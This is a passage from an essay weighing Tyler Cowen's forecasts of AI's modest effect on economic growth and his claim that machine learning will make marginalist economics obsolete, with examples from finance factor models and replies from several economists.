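| Amodei | 10% to 15% | 418 to 814 |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | about 5,100 |

Moll and Imas show that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth if AI replaces enough labour. They doubt this will happen because several other conditions would also have to hold. For example, automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, AI would have to automate research, and people would have to keep spending heavily on the things that machines make. If people spent their money on care from other people or on scarce land instead, growth would slow for the same reason as in the shirt example.

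These are close to Cowen's own reasons. Moll and Imas add an example of how someone can believe in bottlenecks and still expect growth to double. Cowen needs a further argument for why the bottlenecks are so tight that growth rises by only a quarter. His best one is that growth has historically been stable at around 2%, which is a reasonable starting point but a weak guide if AGI is unlike earlier technologies.

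### Does Cowen treat AGI as an ordinary technology?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argue that Cowen makes the same mistake he criticizes in other economists. They say he calls AGI a huge change but predicts its effects as if it were comparable to electricity or the internet.

Byrnes thinks economists in general have learned one set of habits for reasoning about labour and another for capital, and that AGI fits neither. Factories can produce it in large numbers, like a machine, but it can also start companies, invent things and learn a new job, like a person. When a country's population grows, economists don't expect the newcomers to run out of useful work, because a larger population also builds, invents and buys more. Byrnes asks why the same reasoning shouldn't apply to a rapidly growing population of AGIs.

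If he is right, cost disease matters much less. In Cowen's account, some sectors are slow because AI can't do the work or because the people in charge won't let it. An AGI with a good robot body could both make the shirts and look after the patients. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* adds that businesses have a strong incentive to aim innovation at whatever is holding them back, whereas the growth model it discusses spreads innovation evenly over all tasks.

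Cowen answers that the worst bottlenecks are human institutions, and more intelligence doesn't remove them. A drug company can replace its chemists with AI, but it still needs FDA approval. A university with tenured professors and a steady supply of students can ignore AI for years without going bankrupt. Cowen once told someone who works in AI that sitting in on a Faculty Senate meeting would convince them.

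This is a good answer for the AI that exists now, and for a program like o3, which Cowen counted as AGI although it needs people to act on its advice. It is weaker for the AI in the survey's rapid scenario, which could also do most physical work. Laws and habits would still slow that AI down, but new companies could work around many of the people who now cause the delays, and governments that saw other countries getting rich might change their rules. Cowen hasn't shown that these changes wouldn't happen. A forecast for the next ten years depends mostly on how quickly they would, which Byrnes's comparison with a growing population doesn't show.

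### Is the complaint consistent with the forecast?

Economists don't regard half a percentage point as small, even though it is far below Amodei's figures. Karger and colleagues note that the computer boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 points to annual TFP growth, and Cowen expects AI's contribution to last much longer. He can therefore call AI a very important technology without contradicting his forecast.

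He also expects many changes that GDP growth barely reflects. He thinks people will live much longer, most jobs will change radically, and lawyers and consultants will lose status to people who are better at taking the initiative. Two economists could both forecast growth of 2.5%, and one could conclude that AI is a minor topic while the other reorganised his career around it. Cowen's complaint makes sense against the first economist, even though both forecast the same growth.

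But Cowen can't complain that academic economists' growth forecasts are too low, because those in the survey gave the same figure he did. In Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), he told readers that the survey would be "the best set of estimates we have" for some while. He had called the profession blind, but this is high praise for its forecasts, and his remaining complaint is about how much time other economists spend on AI.

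His forecast does conflict with those of governments and banks. Karger and colleagues compared their economists' 2.5% with nine other forecasts of American growth for the rest of the decade, from bodies such as the Federal Reserve, the International Monetary Fund and Goldman Sachs. Eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, was 2.8%. Cowen argues that growth of 2.5% would bring America's $39 trillion debt under control. If he is right, underestimating growth by half a point would be a serious error in a budget forecast.

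## Why Cowen thinks economics itself must change

Cowen expects AI to change economic research far more than it changes the growth rate. In the last chapter of his 2026 book, he argues that marginalism, the habit of explaining choices by the value of one more unit, is becoming obsolete. He finds it "easy to imagine" that in less than 20 years economists will treat it as "a historical curiosity". He expects economists to gradually stop doing marginalist reasoning themselves, without anyone having refuted it, because AI models learn it from their training texts and will do it for them.

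### A field that had already changed

Cowen begins with what economists publish. By one measure he cites, the share of theoretical papers in three leading journals fell by 31.6 percentage points between 1963 and 2011. An ideal paper used to be about 20 pages long and rest on one clean estimate. Now it may be 90 pages long, with many pages of checks on the data, and its subject may be public health or church attendance. Cowen thinks this has made research more reliable. He also thinks hard work and better mathematics now set economists apart, where a shared way of reasoning once did.

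Cowen thinks price theory, which applies a few intuitive ideas about incentives and costs to many kinds of problems, has suffered most. It can explain, for example, why many homeless people live in cities with very high rents. Rents are high where the weather and the parks are good, and someone who pays no rent gets those for free. Cowen says George Mason is the only graduate programme he knows of that still favours this approach. When he interviews job candidates from the top departments, well over half can't answer his price theory questions well, though they can describe their statistical methods in great detail. Steven Levitt, who co-wrote *Freakonomics* and retired from the University of Chicago at 57, says price theory has lost.

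Most of this decline happened before AI could have caused it. The journal figures stop in 2011, Levitt says Milton Friedman was already worried about price theory in the 1990s, and Cowen calls the decline "old news". The figures also don't measure the decline of price theory, because a study of how a sugar tax affects sales of fizzy drinks counts as empirical but uses price theory throughout. For price theory itself, Cowen relies on job interviews and the retirements of a few famous people, and he allows that the candidates may just have been nervous. He makes a good case that economists had turned to data work, which AI is good at, but he hasn't shown that AI pushed marginalism aside.

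### The model with 360,000 factors

AI matters more in Cowen's main example, finance. He considers finance the most successful branch of economics, with the best data, so conditions there favored marginalism. In the 1960s, William Sharpe and others built the capital asset pricing model on the idea that the more money you have, the less an extra dollar is worth to you.

Suppose shares in a carmaker and a gold mine each pay $100 on average. The carmaker's share pays $150 in a boom and $50 in a slump, and the gold mine's does the reverse. Booms and slumps are equally likely, and an extra dollar is worth twice as much to people in a slump, when they have less. The price of each share is then:

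price today = average of (payoff × value of an extra dollar when it arrives)

If an extra dollar is worth 2/3 in a boom and 4/3 in a slump, and we ignore interest, investors will pay about $83 for the carmaker's share and $117 for the gold mine's. They pay more for the gold mine's share because it works like insurance. On average, the carmaker's share earns 20% and the gold mine's loses 14%.

In the capital asset pricing model, the performance of the whole stock market is the measure of good and bad times, so shares that rise and fall most with the market should earn the most. In 1992, Eugene Fama and Kenneth French showed that this sensitivity, called beta, explained almost none of the differences in shares' returns. Researchers turned to "factors", meaning the returns on portfolios built around a trait such as small company size. A standard version of the Fama-French model now has six factors.

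In *APT or “AIPT”?*, Didisheim, Ke and colleagues (2024) used up to 360,000 factors. They started with 130 traits of American shares, such as a company's size and profitability. A program mixes the 130 numbers using random weights and passes the result through a sine and a cosine to give two new traits, and it does this 180,000 times. Each new trait defines a portfolio, and the return on that portfolio is a factor. They then used 360 months of past returns to find the combination of factors with the best return for its risk. They penalized large weights because 360 months of data are too few to determine 360,000 weights. They tested the combination on the following month, then moved forward a month and repeated the process.

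The largest model's errors in explaining average returns were 54.8% smaller than the six-factor model's. Its Sharpe ratio, the average return above a safe investment divided by the volatility, was 3.7, compared with 0.8 for the six-factor model. At 10% annual volatility, an investor would earn 37 percentage points a year above the safe rate with the largest model and 8 with the six-factor model.

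Cowen asks what intuition could lie behind 360,000 factors. Nobody could hold them all in mind, but they are less mysterious than they sound, because the program builds them all from 130 traits that finance researchers already knew about. Using only five traits from the Fama-French model, Didisheim and colleagues still more than doubled that model's Sharpe ratio. The six-factor model they beat wasn't a success for marginalism. They note that Fama and French based their original model on patterns in the data that beta couldn't explain, not on any particular economic theory.

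The new model also still relies on marginalism. Its 360,000 weights estimate the value of an extra dollar to investors at different times, as in the formula above. In their revision of the paper, Didisheim, Ke and colleagues (2025) found that a good year for their portfolio predicts higher industrial production over the next three years, as you would expect if the portfolio captured investors' hopes and fears about the economy. Machine learning has replaced human judgment about which traits matter and how to combine them, but marginalist theory still defines what the program estimates. Cowen could accept this, since he predicts that we will "automate" marginalism, not that it will vanish.

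Later work has complicated the result. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) tested even larger sets of candidate factors and found that a model using only a few of them did modestly better than one using them all. Bryan Kelly, who helped build the 360,000-factor model, had made a related claim that very large models can predict the return on the whole stock market. Guo, Huang and colleagues tested this claim in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) and found that the models couldn't beat a forecast that repeats the average of past returns. Kelly and his co-authors had left the constant term out of their equation, and Guo and colleagues show that the model's apparent skill came from accidentally tracking that average.

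This shows that a huge model's apparent skill can have a mundane explanation, but it doesn't refute the 360,000-factor model, which is mainly about differences between shares. Trading costs are another worry, because a strategy that trades constantly can predict well and still lose money. According to Systematically Biased's *What Drives the Performance of Machine Learning Factor Strategies?*, a landmark earlier study of machine learning and share returns ignored these costs.

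Cowen expects early results to need revision, but he says his argument depends on which method found the profits, not on whether they last. In finance, that method was machine learning. He adds that trading firms increasingly hire mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists ahead of economists. This is probably better evidence than any single paper, because those firms lose money if they hire the wrong people.

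### Machines that propose hypotheses

Cowen's other main claim is that machines now generate ideas as well as test them. Ludwig and Mullainathan's mug-shot study used data on 51,751 cases. Cowen reports that the pixels of the defendant's photograph alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the judges' decisions. Predictable variation is only part of the total, so if everything the researchers knew about a case predicted 20% of the variation, the photograph would account for at most 10%.

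A model of this kind can have tens of millions of parameters, so nobody can find a hypothesis just by inspecting them. Ludwig and Mullainathan had to work out which features the model was responding to. The two main ones were whether the defendant looked well-groomed and whether his face looked heavy-set. Cowen thought the grooming result was obvious and the other less so.

That gives researchers a hypothesis, which they still have to test. Well-groomed defendants may also have better lawyers or more supportive families, and the judge may be responding to those. To learn whether a haircut would help, researchers would have to compare the same defendant with and without one.

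Manning, Zhu and Horton built a system that comes closer to answering such questions. Language models play the bidders at an auction, and the researchers can change one thing and see what happens. They found that feeding the simulation results back to a language model gave better predictions than just asking the model what would happen. But someone still has to check that real people behave like the simulated bidders.

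### From predicting to advising

Cowen sees "no reason to think finance will be the last area" to change. He expects other fields to change more slowly because their data are worse and less money is at stake. People also want to know different things in those fields.

Suppose a ski resort charges $150 on busy Saturdays, when 5,000 people come, and $90 on Tuesdays, when 1,500 come. A program trained only on prices and attendance will link high prices to big crowds and predict attendance very well. But if the owner asks how many people would come on Tuesdays at $150, it will predict 5,000, when the real number would be below 1,500. A correct answer requires either an experiment or some idea of why people ski on Saturdays.

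An investor with a modest sum can use a prediction of share returns without affecting the market, but a government considering a new tax needs to predict the effects of its own action. Much of economics outside finance deals with questions like the government's, so success in predicting share returns is weaker evidence about the rest of the field than Cowen suggests.

Kling recalls in *Tyler Cowen on the state of economics and AI* that economists have had this argument before. In the 1940s, researchers at the National Bureau of Economic Research tracked indicators such as pig-iron production to follow the business cycle. Tjalling Koopmans attacked them in the essay "Measurement without theory", and his side won for the rest of the century. Kling writes that Koopmans "would roll over in his grave" if Cowen is right.

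Cowen's best answer is in a footnote, where he cites a study by Hewitt and colleagues. They used language models to simulate people's responses to experiments, and the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the effects that experimenters actually measured. The models were predicting what a change would do, which is what the ski resort's owner needs to know. The result is impressive, but correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. A model that doubled every effect would still have a correlation of 1. The researchers also needed real experiments to check the predictions. Nobody can run that check in advance for a policy that no country has ever tried, so economists would still want a reason to believe the models' predictions.

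### Kiesling's and Kling's replies

A week after the book appeared, the economist Lynne Kiesling replied to it in Knowledge Problem's *AI, Price Theory, and the Future of Economics Research*. She agrees that the link between intuitive theory and statistical work is under strain, but thinks Cowen draws the wrong conclusion. AI makes coding, literature reviews and routine data analysis cheap. When one input gets cheaper, the things used with it become more valuable, and she thinks those are judgment and economic reasoning, that is, knowing which questions are worth asking and which results apply elsewhere. She expects a revival of work on institutions, such as studies of why a company makes some parts itself and buys others under contract. The evidence for this work is in contracts and meeting records, which AI can now help economists read.

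The argument is neat because it uses price theory to predict the future of price theory. But it only works if judgment stays scarce, and Kiesling's own essay gives a reason to doubt that it will. She discusses a 2025 paper by Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan, who argue that algorithms can take over some tacit parts of science, including deciding which theory fits a given situation. If they are right, AI will make judgment less scarce too.

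Kiesling and Cowen differ mainly over whether economists who are good at marginalist reasoning will be in more demand or less. She says people will still face scarcity and trade-offs whatever AI does, and he never denies it. He points out in his first chapter that you can describe any choice in marginalist terms after the fact. Neither has much evidence yet about the future demand for such economists, which journals and hiring committees will settle over the next decade or so.

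Kling is more concerned with how the machines work than with what economists will be paid for. He calls marginalism an exercise in logic and says that language models are "only logical by accident", because the patterns they follow are often, but not always, logical. He admits that following patterns often works in programming, where the models don't approach a problem as an engineer would.

Kling may be right about how the models work, but "by accident" understates what they can do. AI tools have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, including one about the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, as Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) told economists at Emory University in *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?* A system that can do that can probably handle supply and demand. Choosing the right simplifications of a messy economy is harder, since no proof checker can verify the choice.

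### What Cowen asks for and what he predicts

Cowen gives the profession some advice and also makes predictions about it, and you can take the advice without believing the predictions.

Most of Cowen's advice is about teaching. He wants a third of course time to go to AI, and on EconTalk (2026) he said this need not displace much other material, because students can learn to use AI while they learn the subject. In his own class on the history of economic thought, he requires students to write some papers with AI, holds them to a higher standard and grades the joint product. He also told them to learn David Ricardo's economic model from an AI, so that they could compare its teaching with his the following week. He wants colleges to let each student take one course taught by AI, perhaps with a human coach, and see whether students want more. He also wants students to keep writing without AI,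 mostly because doing so teaches them to think.

A group of leading mathematicians protested about what AI companies were doing to their field. In September 2026, Cowen (2026) replied in *The mathematicians rebel against AI* that mathematicians could give pay, status and promotions to people who explain what a result means, even if an AI proved it first. The same advice would suit economists, who also control their own journals and promotions.

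In the same post he predicts that fewer economists will carry marginalist ideas in their heads, because they will get the right answer by pressing a button. He calls this "disturbing, and not altogether pleasant for me personally", but expects it to benefit economic science enormously.

The prediction doesn't fit well with his advice about writing. If students must write unaided to learn to think, they probably need to practise price theory unaided too. Otherwise, an economist who presses the button won't notice when the answer is wrong, just as the ski resort's owner might not. Cowen doesn't discuss this, but it is a good reason to keep teaching marginalism even if machines become better at it than people.

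### What AI does for economists now

Acemoglu doubts that AI has changed economic research very deeply so far. When Cowen asked him on Conversations with Tyler in July 2026 whether it would raise his output, he said economists use it to save labour. He knew of nobody, himself included, who was using it to generate ideas they couldn't have had otherwise. He said he could write three more below-average papers, but "nobody would care, and nobody should care". He is excited about one use, turning historical texts into numbers that economists can analyse, though he said this hadn't yet led to big breakthroughs.

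Cowen replied that people can't always predict which of their works will succeed, so a researcher who produces more will probably produce more good work. Acemoglu admitted that he often overrates his papers, but said he can usually spot the weak ones. If AI mainly helps with the weak ones, Cowen's argument is much less convincing.

Saving labour can still change a profession a great deal. Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to early 2017. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what its staff of about 35 did then. He had earlier told a reporter that he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose today's AI systems over 20 staff with current or future doctorates. The reaction was generally negative, including from friends and former colleagues.

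The estimate is Furman's own judgment, and nobody has tried running the council this way. But he has held both junior and senior jobs there, and he specifies which tasks he means. As a junior staffer in the 1990s, he tracked economic data, wrote short memos and drafted reports. He thinks AI under senior direction could do 95% of that job, and says the other 5% included fetching the economist Joseph Stiglitz a new tie after a spill. AI couldn't do the chair's job, which is mostly briefing the president, testifying to Congress and sitting in meetings. Furman also limits his claim to reproducing the council's past work, and considers what it should do in future a separate and more important question.

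So Furman and Acemoglu can both be right, because a council that does the same work with 25 fewer people has saved a lot of labour without having any new ideas. Goldsmith-Pinkham divides work like this into producing something, checking that it is correct and judging whether it was what you wanted. He says AI has rapidly cut the cost of the first part.

Economists have traditionally learned to check and judge work by spending years producing it. Furman says he wouldn't be the person he is today without the junior job that he now thinks AI could do. Kiesling has the same worry about graduate students, who learn research by doing its smaller tasks. Cowen's proposal that students keep writing without AI would help a little, but it wouldn't help a 23-year-old whom the council no longer needs to hire.
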